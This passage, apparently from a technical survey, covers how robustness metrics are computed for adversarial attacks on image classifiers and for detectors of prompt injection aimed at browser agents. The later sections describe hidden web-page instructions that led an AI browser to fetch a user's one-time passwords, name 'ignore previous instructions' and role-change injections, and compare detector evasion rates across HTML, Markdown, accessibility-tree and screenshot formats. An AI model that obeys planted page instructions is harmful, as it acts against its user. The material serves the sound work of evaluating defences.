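Yun and colleagues found that attacks often cause a sudden large change at one or a few layers of a neural network. Cropping, flipping and random noise rarely do this. Their detector looks for inconsistencies between layers and learns only from natural images. Against ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10, its AUROC is 99.99% for AutoAttack and 95.95% for Square. The table shows the system's robust accuracy under three other attacks, all with an L∞ limit of 8/255.

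| Attack | Takes the detector into account | Robust accuracy at 5% FPR | Robust accuracy at 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | No | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| Orthogonal-PGD | Yes | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| End-to-end PGD | Yes | 20.7% | 68.5% |

SimBA, which uses only the classifier's outputs, reduces the accuracy of the classifier alone to 5.5%, but the detector catches almost all of its successful attacks. The end-to-end attack raises the classifier's error and lowers the detector's score at the same time, and at a false positive rate of 5% it defeats the whole system on about four images in five. The attacks also differ in how they search, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the entire gap between them.

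The end-to-end attack has a setting that balances its two aims. The table gives the robust accuracy for the most damaging of three values of this setting, 20.7%. The other two values left robust accuracies of 22.6% and 23.4% at an FPR of 5%. Yun and colleagues report each value separately, so 20.7% is only an upper limit on the robust accuracy against an attacker who tries all three on each image.

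Even when attackers know the detector, which detector ranks higher depends on how much the attack may change the image. Yun and colleagues compare their detector with an earlier one, BEYOND, under the Orthogonal-PGD attack. With a limit of 0.01 and an FPR of 5%, BEYOND has the higher robust accuracy, at 88.4% against 75.4% for their detector. With a limit of 8/255, about three times as large, BEYOND has the lower robust accuracy, at 13.8% against 33.7%.

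Robust accuracy also depends on how well the classifier itself resists attacks. When Yun and colleagues paired their detector with an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy under the end-to-end attack rose to at least 93% at an FPR of 5%. That is a good result for the system, but it doesn't show how much the detector contributed.

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tests a different kind of detector, which decides whether an image is real or AI-generated. The detector is the only classifier, so fooling the classifier also means evading the detector. The attacks alter generated images to look real and real images to look generated, so a successful attacker can push the AUROC to 0%.

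When the attacker had full access to the detector and could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, the AUROC was 0% for five of the seven detectors tested and 3% and 5% for the other two. Eddoubi and colleagues then tested each detector on images made to fool the other six. One detector, W20, had an AUROC of at least 93% on five of these sets and 1% on the sixth, which targeted a detector with a similar design. An attacker with the right substitute detector could therefore defeat W20 almost completely, even though its average AUROC over the six sets is about 79%.

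An attacker with full access has to create a new attack for each detector, so Eddoubi and colleagues also released a fixed set of 216,000 altered images aimed at all seven detectors at once. They altered each of 24,000 originals with three search methods, at three limits on the size of the change. The table shows how five detectors that were not used to create the set performed on the images from one search method at the 16/255 limit.

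| Detector | AUROC without attack | AUROC under attack | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 70% | 56% | **20.0%** |
| AIDE | 78% | 60% | 22.1% |
| DDD | 89% | **67%** | 24.9% |
| DDA | 93% | 34% | 62.9% |
| OmniAID | 78% | 15% | 81.1% |

Eddoubi and colleagues call the relative drop the attack success rate, although it doesn't measure the share of attacks that succeed. Effort has the smallest drop, partly because it performed worse before the attacks, while DDD still separates real from generated images best under attack. The paper doesn't report how often at least one of the nine altered versions of an image fools a detector, but anyone could calculate this for a new detector using the released images.

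Eddoubi and colleagues say that a detector that fails on their images isn't robust, but one that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it. The same is true of MEAD, whose collection contains no attack aimed at the detector.

### Combining detectors against the worst attack

If each detector misses different attacks, a defender can run several and combine their scores. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) proposes a rule for combining them, in response to MEAD, which showed the problem but did not solve it. The paper assumes that the defender has ready-made detectors, each good at catching at least one of the attacks, but has no data to train a new one and does not know which attack is coming.

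For a given image, detector $k$ outputs $q_k$, its probability that someone has altered the image. The rule looks for a combined probability $q$ that is as close as possible to the detector it disagrees with most:

$$q^\star = \arg\min_q \; \max_k \; D(q_k \,\|\, q),$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the two predictions. This is a minimax rule, since it minimises the maximum disagreement. The solution is a weighted average of the detectors' outputs, with weights that a standard algorithm calculates afresh for each image.

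Suppose four detectors give probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their average is 0.3. The minimax result is 0.5, the midpoint of 0.9 and 0.1, and it would be the same if only one detector had given 0.1. With a threshold of 0.4, the minimax rule flags the image and the average doesn't. Flagging it is right if the first detector is the only one that can detect this attack. But if the image is natural and the first detector has raised a false alarm, the minimax rule still flags it, because it can't distinguish the two cases.

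Its guarantee therefore depends on having an effective detector for every attack. For a new attack, the error is provably at most the old error plus two terms, one for how much the new attacked images differ from the old ones and one for any change in what counts as an attacked image. The first term can be as large as 2, while an error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't limit the error on a very different attack.

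To test the rule, they trained four small detectors, each on attacks that used a different one of MEAD's objectives. The detectors take only the classifier's output scores as input, and NSS clearly outperforms each of them. The four combined under the minimax rule are consistently comparable to NSS and in many cases better. The attackers still had no information about the defence, so the results don't show how well the combination would work against someone who attacked the classifier and all four detectors together.

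## MultiRobustBench: scoring a model against the best result on each attack

Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, and neither an average nor a union accounts for this. An accuracy of 40% may be the best anyone has achieved against one attack and a poor result against another. If even the best classifier can only guess among ten classes under one attack, its accuracy there is about 10%, and no classifier can have a union accuracy much above that, however well it handles the other attacks. Dai and colleagues raise this objection to the union and a similar one to the average. Their benchmark, MultiRobustBench, divides each accuracy by the best accuracy that a classifier trained for that attack can reach.

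### 180 attacks and two ratios

The benchmark tests 16 published CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine types of attack:

- L1, L2 and L∞ noise, using two of AutoAttack's search programs.
- ReColor, which shifts colours.
- StAdv, which moves individual pixels slightly, and elastic attacks, which warp the picture smoothly.
- Two attacks that alter the JPEG-compressed form of the picture, one with an L1 limit and one with an L∞ limit.
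- LPIPS attacks, which limit how different the picture looks to another neural network.

Each attack type comes in 20 strengths, which makes 180 attacks. Many are stronger than usual, with 14 of the 20 L∞ strengths above the standard limit of 8/255 and 16 of the 20 L2 strengths above 0.5.

Let $a(P)$ be the classifier's accuracy under attack $P$ and $a^*(P)$ the reference accuracy for that attack. The competitiveness ratio (CR) has an average form and a worst form:

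$$\text{CR}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{100}{K}\sum_P \frac{a(P)}{a^*(P)}, \qquad \text{CR}_{\text{worst}} = 100 \times \min_P \frac{a(P)}{a^*(P)}.$$

$K$ is 181 here because Dai and colleagues count "no attack" as one more case.

Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, so Dai and colleagues estimate it. For each attack, they train three copies of a small network, ResNet-18, on images altered by that attack and use the mean accuracy as the reference. Because the reference comes from one training recipe on one small network, a larger network could beat it and score above 100 on that attack. In the average form of the score, this would offset a poor result on another attack. Dai and colleagues chose ResNet-18 to save time, and see it as an advantage that the score can also capture gains from better architectures. From each training run, they keep the version of the network that does best on the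 test images, which probably makes the references slightly too high.

The table shows the top three classifiers on each form of the ratio.

| Form | Place | Training | CR | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | L1, L2 and L∞ attacks and learned noise, with extra data | 67.76 | 88.87% |
| Average | 2 | L2 attacks, with a million synthetic images | 65.44 | 91.79% |
| Average | 3 | As the first, without extra data | 63.54 | 81.45% |
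| Worst | 1 | LPIPS attacks, with a penalty for inconsistent outputs | 3.30 | 72.47% |
| Worst | 2 | LPIPS attacks | 3.04 | 71.58% |
| Worst | 3 | No attacks, with a penalty for reacting to random noise | 2.47 | 72.14% |

Of the 16 classifiers, the three that rank highest by worst-case ratio rank fourth to sixth by average ratio and have the lowest accuracy on unaltered images.

A worst ratio of 3.30 means that under some attack the classifier reaches 3.3% of the reference accuracy. The reference can't exceed 100%, so the classifier labels at most 3.3% of the images correctly, while random guessing would get 10%. This is the basis for Dai and colleagues' finding that every existing model does worse than guessing in the worst case. A program that answered "cat" every time would be right on 10% of CIFAR-10 under any attack, and its worst ratio of at least 10 would be three times the leader's.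 (The benchmark's rules exclude such a program, because they require nonzero gradients.)

The finding concerns one attack out of 180 for each classifier, and that attack may be very strong. Attacks that move pixels around are the hardest for these classifiers. Averaged over the 20 strengths, the best result is 38.48 on elastic attacks and 50.35 on StAdv. Neither comes from a classifier in the top three on the overall average. Dai and colleagues also trained their own networks and found that longer training usually raised the average ratio and lowered the worst one. An untrained network guesses, so its accuracy is about 10% even under the worst attack, and training can lower its worst-case accuracy below that.

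The "worst case" here is the whole attack with the worst rescaled score, so this is a worst-cell measure, not a union. The distinction hardly matters for these 16 classifiers, because each has an accuracy of at most 3.3% under at least one attack, and its union accuracy can't be higher than that.

### The stability constant

MultiRobustBench has a second score for how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. A classifier trained to resist L2 changes of up to 0.50 shouldn't collapse at 0.51. Dai and colleagues measure an attack's difficulty by the error of the reference network trained against it, $e(P) = 1 - a^*(P)$. The stability constant (SC) is

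$$\text{SC} = \max_{P_1,\,P_2} \frac{|a(P_1) - a(P_2)|}{|e(P_1) - e(P_2)|},$$

where $P_1$ is an attack used in training (or no attack), $P_2$ is any other attack in the suite, and their difficulties differ by at most three percentage points. Lower is better. If a classifier scores 65% on a familiar attack and 45% on a new one, and the reference errors are 30% and 32%, this pair gives 20/2 = 10.

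The published constants are far larger, at 4,947 for the leader in the worst form and 5,823 for the runner-up. Two accuracies can't differ by more than 100 points, so a constant of 4,947 requires two attacks whose reference errors differ by at most 0.02 of a point. For instance, a 16.49-point gap in accuracy gives exactly 4,947 when the reference errors differ by one image in the 30,000 of three test runs. Retraining the reference networks would shift their errors by more than that, so the constant probably depends a good deal on chance. Dai and colleagues found that changing the three-point limit rarely affected the result, probably because the pairs of attacks with the closest reference errors determine it.

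The constant also depends on which attacks the developer used in training. The MultiRobustBench website advises comparing it only between classifiers trained on the same types of attack. Among the five classifiers trained on all three norms, it ranges from 1,494 to 2,502, with AVG training the least stable. The classifier in third place on the worst form has a constant of only 1.75, but its developers used no attacks in training, which leaves very few pairs to compare. With a limit of one point, its constant falls to zero.

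### Changing the reference changes the ranking

Suppose classifier X is 60% accurate under one attack and 20% accurate under another, while Y is 40% and 30% accurate. The table gives both forms of the ratio for three sets of references.

| References | X, average | Y, average | X, worst | Y, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 83.3 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 80% and 30% | 70.8 | **75.0** | **66.7** | 50.0 |
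| 60% and 60% | **66.7** | 58.3 | 33.3 | **50.0** |

X and Y tie with the first references. If someone then reaches 80% on the first attack, Y moves ahead on the average, but if someone instead reaches 60% on the second, X moves ahead. The worst form gives the opposite winner in each case. The ranking changes even though neither classifier has been changed or retested.

Dividing by the reference gives each point of accuracy a weight of $1/a^*(P)$, so a point counts for less on an attack with a higher reference. X leads by 20 points on the first attack and Y by 10 on the second, so X has the higher average when $20/a^*_1$ is greater than $10/a^*_2$, that is, when the first reference is less than twice the second. Leaderboard organisers who use these ratios should therefore publish the references and either keep them fixed or recalculate every entry when they change.

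The order of the arithmetic also matters. With references of 60% and 30%, X and Y tie when their ratios are averaged. Dividing the average accuracy by the average reference instead gives X 40/45, or 88.9, and Y 35/45, or 77.8. Dividing the lowest accuracy by the lowest reference gives X 66.7 and Y 100. Dai and colleagues tried both alternatives on the real leaderboard. Dividing the averages left the top three in the same order. Dividing the minimums kept the same three classifiers at the top of the worst-case list but reversed their order.

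Normalised scores are also easy to misread. If the reference accuracy is 20%, a classifier with 18% accuracy scores 90, although the attacker succeeds on 82% of images. Researchers can use the ratio to see how much room for improvement current training methods leave, but a buyer who wants to know how often a product will fail needs the raw accuracy.

### UAR and its successor

An earlier score with the same purpose is unforeseen attack robustness (UAR). Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, wanted to know how classifiers cope with attacks that their developers hadn't trained them on. They tested 48 adversarially trained classifiers on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in a hundred classes. For each type of attack they measured accuracy at six strengths, $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_6$, and calculated

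$$\text{UAR} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} a(\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} a^*(\varepsilon_k)}.$$

The references again come from networks trained on the attack itself, here ResNet-50. The mean of the UARs for L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks is the mUAR. (Gabor attacks cover the picture with a wavy pattern.)

Dai and colleagues object that the difficulty of each attack type can still bias the mUAR, because it weights all types equally. That seems overstated, since UAR already divides each type's total by a reference for the same type. The two scores differ more in how they treat attack strengths. CR divides accuracy by the reference at each strength and then averages the results, while UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing, which weights each strength in proportion to its reference. The strongest attacks have low references, so they have little effect on UAR.

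For example, Kang and colleagues' references for the JPEG attack fall from 85.0% at the weakest strength to 1.1% at the strongest. If a classifier's accuracy at the strongest setting rises from 1% to 2%, the average of the six ratios rises by about 15 points, but the UAR rises by only 0.3. UAR is less sensitive to small errors in the references, but it hardly reflects performance under the strongest attacks.

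Kang and colleagues also use the reference accuracies to choose the attack strengths. For each attack type, they pick the six strengths whose reference accuracies are closest to those for L∞, so that the types are about equally difficult before any division. The match is imperfect, since at the highest strength the reference accuracy is 12.9% for L∞ and 64.7% for fog.

Their results show that a classifier can become more robust to one attack but less robust overall. When they raised the limit in L∞ training from 4 to 16, the UAR for L∞ rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the mUAR fell from 42.3 to 37.5. A developer who tested only L∞ would have chosen the classifier with the worse overall score. Training on L2 attacks gave a higher mUAR, of up to 50.7, and adding L∞ attacks raised it only to 50.9.

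Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper in 2023 under the same title and dropped the reference accuracies. Their new score, UA2, is the average accuracy under eight attacks, each at one medium strength. It is simpler and equals the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the eight at random. But an attack on which classifiers' accuracies differ widely now has more influence on the ranking. Among the ten classifiers in their main table, accuracy ranges from 0% to 52.6% under the JPEG attack, but only from 0.3% to 17.2% under a pixelation attack.

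Human performance could also serve as a reference. Kaufmann and colleagues had people label the attacked pictures, and they got between 80.2% and 93.4% right, depending on the attack, compared with 95.4% for unaltered pictures. Dividing by figures so close together would change little, though it would correct somewhat for the glitch attack, which had the lowest figure. Raters judged 16% of the glitch pictures too corrupted or ambiguous to label.

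### Counting one attack twice

Every average gives each attack a weight, even if the evaluator never chose one. Adding a near-copy of an attack almost doubles that attack's share. The table illustrates this with two of Kaufmann and colleagues' classifiers: DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled pictures, and a ViT-base classifier that had L∞ adversarial training. Only the first and last rows come directly from the published results. The normalised rows divide each accuracy by the highest in the same published table of ten classifiers.

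| Measure | DINOv2 | ViT-base, L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight attacks (UA2) | **27.7%** | 25.8% |
| Average with JPEG counted twice | 26.2% | **28.8%** |
| Normalised average | **78.1** | 69.5 |
| Normalised average with JPEG counted twice | 72.5 | **72.9** |
| Lowest accuracy under any attack | **14.2%** | 8.1% |

Counting JPEG twice puts ViT-base ahead, because it labels 52.6% of those pictures correctly and DINOv2 only 14.3%. Normalising widens DINOv2's original lead but doesn't prevent the reversal, because the reference corrects for an attack's difficulty, which doesn't change when the attack is counted twice. The lowest accuracy doesn't change either, and an exact copy of an attack wouldn't change the union accuracy. A near-copy could lower the union accuracy, but only by the few images that no other attack breaks.

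Some attacks in MultiRobustBench may be near-copies of each other. It has two JPEG attacks, and Dai and colleagues describe its elastic attack as based on StAdv. Kang and colleagues' mUAR, by contrast, includes one JPEG attack and one elastic attack.

(DINOv2's lead may be an illusion for another reason. A standard gradient search with an L∞ limit of 4/255 left it with an accuracy of 15.3%, but two of AutoAttack's searches reduced this to 0%. All eight UA2 attacks use the standard kind of search, so stronger ones might lower its other results too.)

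One remedy is to average within families of similar attacks and then across families. MultiRobustBench's nine types could form five families: norms, JPEG, pixel movement, colour and LPIPS. The three norms' combined weight would fall from a third to a fifth, and the colour attack's weight would rise from a ninth to a fifth. But the evaluator has to decide what counts as a family, and a family with a single member can become too influential, as the rotation attack did in MEAD. Item-level results can help with this decision, since two attacks that break nearly the same images on many different classifiers can reasonably share one weight.

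The other remedy is to weight each attack by how often it is likely to occur. Dai and colleagues' framework allows this, but their leaderboard weights all 181 cases equally because nobody knows the real frequencies. Unaltered images therefore have a weight of 0.55%, although they would be the great majority in most services. Suppose 99% of a service's images are unaltered. The classifier in second place on the average form is 2.92 points more accurate on unaltered images than the leader, so it makes about 29 fewer mistakes on them for every 1,000 images the service receives. Only ten of those 1,000 images are attacked, so the leader could make at most ten fewer mistakes on them. The runner-up is therefore the better choice for that service if the aim is to minimize total mistakes. An evaluator who has real frequencies should apply them to the raw accuracies, because a weighted average of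 ratios doesn't give the expected share of mistakes.

The mix of tasks affects the weights in an overall score, just as the mix of attacks does. Lan and colleagues also tested decision models on images with common distortions, counting a success only if the distortion hadn't changed the right answer. One model, StandardOne-8B, had the highest attack success rate on four datasets and the lowest on FinQA, which contains questions about financial reports. A bank comparing models by their overall rates would mark this one down, even though it resisted best on material like the bank's own.

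### Leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, the best-known public ranking of image classifiers, still ranks them separately by type of attack. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much ordinary accuracy robust classifiers give up, takes its data from the four RobustBench tracks, each with one norm and one limit. The CIFAR-10 tracks have 98 classifiers for L∞ and 20 for L2, while the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet tracks, both for L∞, have 38 and 30. A high rank in one track may not predict robustness to other attacks. The ten classifiers in *Auto-ART* were all leading entries in the CIFAR-10 track for L∞, but they did much worse in the worst case across norms than on average.

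MultiRobustBench's website covers the same nine attack types as the 2023 paper and uses only CIFAR-10. Visitors can choose which attacks count toward the scores they see, but their choices don't affect the official ranking. Dai and colleagues name running time as the main obstacle to testing larger networks and images. Each new classifier needs results for 180 attacks, and a new dataset would also need new reference networks for all 180 attacks.

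AttackBench, a newer leaderboard described in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), scores attacks against a reference. It runs many attacks on the same classifiers and records the lowest accuracy that any attack leaves a classifier with at each size of change. An attack scores well if it stays close to this record at every size. The record has the same weakness as Dai and colleagues' references, because a stronger new attack can lower the scores of all the earlier ones.

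## Prompt-injection detectors shown the same page in several formats

The attacks on image classifiers were all delivered as images, but a web page can reach a detector as source code, text or an image. A detector that recognises a planted instruction in one format may miss it in another. Evaluators therefore have to treat each format as a separate input channel and combine results across channels as well as attack methods.

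### Why browser agents read pages in different formats

A language model receives the user's request and the material to work on as one input, and it can't always tell which parts to treat as instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in the material. Browser agents, language models that operate a browser for a user, are especially exposed because anyone can publish a web page. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security team at Brave, a browser company. The team hid instructions in a page, and when a user asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise it, Comet carried out actions such as fetching one-time passwords from the user's email.

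Agents differ in how they read a page:

- HTML is the source code. It includes comments and hidden text, and it is long. One form field can take more than 100 lines.
- Markdown is plain text with light marks for headings, links and lists.
- The accessibility tree keeps the role and label of each element, which cuts the same field to a few lines. It leaves gaps where the site's developer didn't label things properly.
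- A screenshot shows the layout as a person sees it, but models often misjudge small targets such as the days in a calendar.

Vardanyan, whose company makes a browser agent, recommends combining the accessibility tree with occasional screenshots. An attacker can exploit the differences between formats, because a comment in the source code never shows up in a screenshot, and words drawn inside a photograph may appear only in the screenshot.

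### The same injection in four formats

BrowseSafe++ has 38,675 pairs of pages, each consisting of an attacked page and the same page without the injection. Chen and colleagues included every injection in all four formats. The training set has 29,500 pairs and the test set has 9,175.

The clean copy of each page prevents a detector from scoring well by recognising topics or layouts that happen to be common among attacked pages. Using four formats separates the effect of the format from that of the attack. If a detector catches an injection in the HTML but misses it in the Markdown, neither the page nor the wording of the attack can explain the difference, because both are the same.

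Most of the injections (32,187) come from live websites that a deployed browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues kept the injections unchanged but rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy. The evasion rates are probably too low because of how they found the injections. The agent's injection classifier had flagged about 603,000 of the 1.15 million candidate pages, and the rest matched a list of suspicious text patterns. Three language models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an injection, and the page stayed in only if at least four of the six votes were yes. The collection therefore contains few attacks that current models don't recognise. GPT-5.5, one of the three voters, was also one of the detectors tested.

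### Results for the three text formats

Chen and colleagues asked 16 models to classify every test page in HTML, Markdown and accessibility-tree form. They also trained a small detector of their own, BrowseSafe-Guard. They report accuracy, FPR and F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged pages that really are attacked) and recall (the share of attacked pages that the detector flags). Since half of the test pages are attacked, the evasion rate follows from the other figures:

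$$\text{evasion rate} = 2\,(1 - \text{accuracy}) - \text{FPR}.$$

The evasion rates in the table are calculated this way. (Claude Opus 5.5 gave no valid answer on 4% to 5% of pages, and its rates allow for the slightly uneven mix that remained.)

| Detector | HTML: F1 | Evasion | FPR | Markdown: F1 | Evasion | FPR | Accessibility tree: F1 | Evasion | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
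| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 93.26 | 6.2% | 7.4% | 92.98 | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 3.5% | 14.3% | 91.30 | 3.3% | 15.1% | 91.55 | 3.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 2.4% | 21.0% | 88.96 | 2.9% | 21.2% | 89.67 | 3.2% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.85 | 1.9% | 22.7% | 90.07 | 2.3% | 19.2% | 90.74 | 2.4% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 | 1.1% | 25.3% | 89.54 | 1.9% | 21.0% | 87.44 | 0.8% | 27.6% |
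| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 20.5% | 4.0% | 84.89 | 23.2% | 3.8% | 84.44 | 23.2% | 4.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 72.19 | 26.4% | 30.3% | 70.11 | 38.0% | 14.8% | 70.63 | 26.3% | 35.0% |

BrowseSafe-Guard has the highest F1 in every format, but it had a large advantage. Several of the authors work at Perplexity, and they trained the detector on the benchmark's training pairs, which came from the same pipeline as the test pairs. The other models had only a written prompt, which describes HTML pages. Chen and colleagues used that prompt unchanged for the other formats, which may have lowered the prompted models' scores on them.

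GPT-5.5 has a higher F1 score than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 on HTML, but Gemini scores highest of the three on the other two formats, and Sonnet scores higher than GPT-5.5 on Markdown. Of the 136 pairs of detectors, 14 change order between HTML and Markdown. Twelve of those 14 pairs are among six models whose F1 scores on HTML are within about two points of each other.

These changes come more from false alarms than from missed attacks. Sonnet has the lowest evasion rate in every format, followed by Gemini and then GPT-5.5. On HTML, their order by F1 is the reverse, because Sonnet also flags the most clean pages. The best model by F1 depends on the format, but a buyer who cares mainly about missed attacks would choose Sonnet for all of them.

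The way refusals are scored can also change a model's rank by several places. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42% of attacked HTML pages and 18% of clean ones. On the pages it answered, its F1 was 90.44, the third highest. If each refusal counts as a flag, as NIST counted faces that an algorithm failed to process, its F1 falls to 86.56, which ranks eighth. An agent that gets no answer about a page has to either block the page or risk using it, so a score based only on answered pages doesn't describe any real deployment.

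BrowseSafe-Guard shows the format's effect most clearly because it outputs a score, so Chen and colleagues could set its threshold separately for each format before testing. The rule against re-tuning for each attack allows this, since a defender always knows which format the detector is reading. At a stricter setting, its FPR is about 1% in all three formats (0.8% on HTML, 0.9% on Markdown and 1.2% on the accessibility tree). Its evasion rate at that setting, calculated from F1 and FPR, is 2.8% on HTML and about six times as high, 16.5%, on each of the other two.

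Part of that gap may be an artefact. The evaluators cut Markdown pages off after 40,000 characters, so the detector may never have received an injection near the end of a long page. Truncation can't easily explain why recall on Markdown fell by 14 to 16 points for some attack types, such as instructions that assign the model a new role, but by only 4 points for those that openly tell it to ignore previous instructions. It also can't explain the losses on the accessibility tree. Inserting the injections may also have left traces in the HTML that a trained detector could learn. GPT-6 Astra, which had no such training, did almost equally well in all three formats.

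### From text to screenshots

Chen and colleagues trained a second version of BrowseSafe-Guard for screenshots and tested four prompted models on them. None of the four was among the strongest models in the text test. The table compares each detector's F1 score on screenshots with its score on its best text format.

| Detector | Text: F1 | Evasion | FPR | Screenshot: F1 | Evasion | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
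| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 2% | 1% | 93.32 | 7% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.23 | 10% | 26% | 78.70 | 17% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90 | 2% | 67% | 64.81 | 36% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78.43 | 10% | 39% | 37.53 | 75% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | | | | 34.46 | 77% | 12% |

Flash-Lite is only slightly worse on screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano misses three-quarters of the attacks on screenshots, but it also flags far fewer clean pages than it does on text. It may be unable to read the injections in screenshots, or it may be more reluctant to flag screenshots at all. Prompted models answer yes or no, so the evaluator can't adjust a threshold to tell which explanation is right. Haiku's results change in the same way, but less. A developer choosing between Haiku and nano based on their text results would pick nano, even though its F1 on screenshots is much lower than Haiku's.

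About 750 of the attacked test pages are labeled as having the injection in a source-code comment, hidden text or some other place that a screenshot doesn't normally show. These pages all passed the check that the injection appears in every format, so the labels may describe where each injection originally was. If the check passed some pages by mistake, the screenshot detectors are being counted as wrong for missing text that wasn't in the screenshot.

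Some detectors are built specifically for screenshots. *SnapGuard* (2026) combines visual signs of tampering with text recovered from the image and reports an F1 of 75, compared with 71 for a prompted GPT-4o. These scores can't be compared with those in the table, which come from different attacks and pages.

### Two opposite unions

GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, shows how far the combined figures can diverge. It flags 73.6% of attacked pages in HTML, 62.0% in Markdown and 73.7% as accessibility trees. Chen and colleagues report that it flags 87.68% of them in at least one of the three formats, and that 18.49% of these it flags in one format only. The remaining shares follow by arithmetic:

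1. The attacks caught in exactly one format are 18.49% of 87.68%, or 16.2% of all attacks.
2. This leaves 71.5% caught in two or three formats.
3. The three separate recalls add up to 209.3%, and this sum counts each attack once for every format in which the model catches it. The share caught in all three formats is therefore 209.3 − 16.2 − 2 × 71.5, or about 50%.
4. About 21% are caught in exactly two formats, and 12% in none.

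These are estimates from rounded figures, and the any-format recall covers only pages with a valid answer in all three formats. Readers can check the estimates against Chen and colleagues' chart of the measured shares.

The union evasion rate counts the attacks that evade the detector in at least one format. A union of detections does the opposite and leaves only the attacks that evade it in every format. With $s_{ij}$ equal to 1 if attack $i$ evades in format $j$, their share is

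$$\text{evades in every format} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j s_{ij}.$$

| Measure | Evasion rate | Situation it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Evades in every format | 12% | The defender scans all three formats and blocks the page if any is flagged |
| Average over formats | 30% | Agents read each format equally often |
| Worst format | 38% | The agent reads Markdown |
| Evades in at least one format | 50% | The attacker can choose the format for each page |

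The two unions differ by a factor of four, although they come from the same detector and pages. Which one applies depends on who controls the format. Attackers rarely control it directly, since the agent's developer decides how the agent reads a page. But suppose one company uses the same detector to protect three agents that each read a different format. An attacker who publishes a page that all three visit needs the detector to miss it in only one format, which would happen for half of the attacked pages. If the company instead scans every page in all three formats and blocks it for all three agents after a single flag, only 12% get through.

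If misses in different formats were independent, 2.6% of attacks would evade detection in every format and 66% would evade it in at least one. The true figure is higher for every format and lower for at least one, because some injections are hard for GPT-OSS to recognise in any format.

### False alarms when every format is scanned

Scanning a page in several formats also gives a detector several chances to flag a clean page. GPT-OSS flags 30.3% of clean pages in HTML, 14.8% in Markdown and 35.0% as accessibility trees. As with a union of evasions, these rates only bound the share flagged in at least one format, here between 35% and 80%. The true share depends on how much the false alarms in each format fall on the same pages. Chen and colleagues report recall for flagging a page in at least one format, but not the matching false positive rate.

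Suppose an agent visits 1,000 pages, of which ten are attacked. Scanning only the accessibility trees catches about 7.4 of the ten attacks and blocks 346 clean pages. Scanning all three formats catches 8.8 attacks and blocks between 346 and 793 clean pages. A vendor who advertised only the rise in recall from 74% to 88% would leave out the false alarms, which are most of what a customer would notice. Clean pages that resemble attacks, such as articles about prompt injection, may well cause even more false alarms.

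For some detectors, the range of possible FPRs can be narrow enough to show whether scanning all three formats helps. DeepSeek V3.1 also gains from scanning all three. Its recall rises to about 86%, nearly matching GPT-OSS, and its any-format FPR is at most 41%. BrowseSafe-Guard gains almost nothing. On HTML alone, it misses 2.1% of attacks and flags 1.4% of clean pages. At its ordinary thresholds, adding the other two text formats could catch at most the missed 2.1% of attacks, but would raise the FPR to between 7.4% and 14.5%.

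A detector can read a different format from the agent it protects. For example, a developer whose agent reads accessibility trees could have BrowseSafe-Guard check the HTML. This is safe only if the HTML contains everything the agent will see. The design of BrowseSafe++ guarantees this for its own pages, but a real attacker could put the instruction in an image.

### Attacks that exist mainly in one format

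*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also tests detectors on attacks of that kind. It collects examples of six published attacks on browser agents, as 991 pieces of text and 2,022 images, and runs separate detectors on the two sets. One text detector, PromptArmor, and one image detector are both GPT-4o with nearly the same prompt, so comparing them comes close to testing one model on both text and images. The evasion rates in the table are calculated from the published detection rates.

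| Attack | Evasion as text | Evasion as screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up: a fake pop-up window | 99% | 25% |
| WASP: instructions in forum posts and issue reports | 39% | 7% |
| VPI: instructions in pop-ups, emails and messages | 13% | 6% |
| EIA: a fake form field that asks for personal data (explicit instructions only) | 8% | 22% |
| VWA-adv: a subtly altered product picture | 87% | 100% |
| WebInject: invisible changes to pixels | | 100% |

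No format is best for every attack. GPT-4o misses nearly all of the pop-ups when it reads their text, which is often a harmless-looking request to click on something, but it recognises three-quarters of them in screenshots. EIA's form fields are designed to blend into the page, so they are easier to catch as text. Pixel changes that people can't see escape it entirely. (For VWA-adv, the text is the caption that another model generates from the altered picture.)

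This comparison is less controlled than the one in BrowseSafe++. The text detector receives a short passage from the page, while the image detector receives the whole page, so the rates differ because of context as well as format. The sets also don't match item by item, since each of 62 EIA texts appears in eight screenshots. Computing a union over text and screenshots would first require a rule for matching them.

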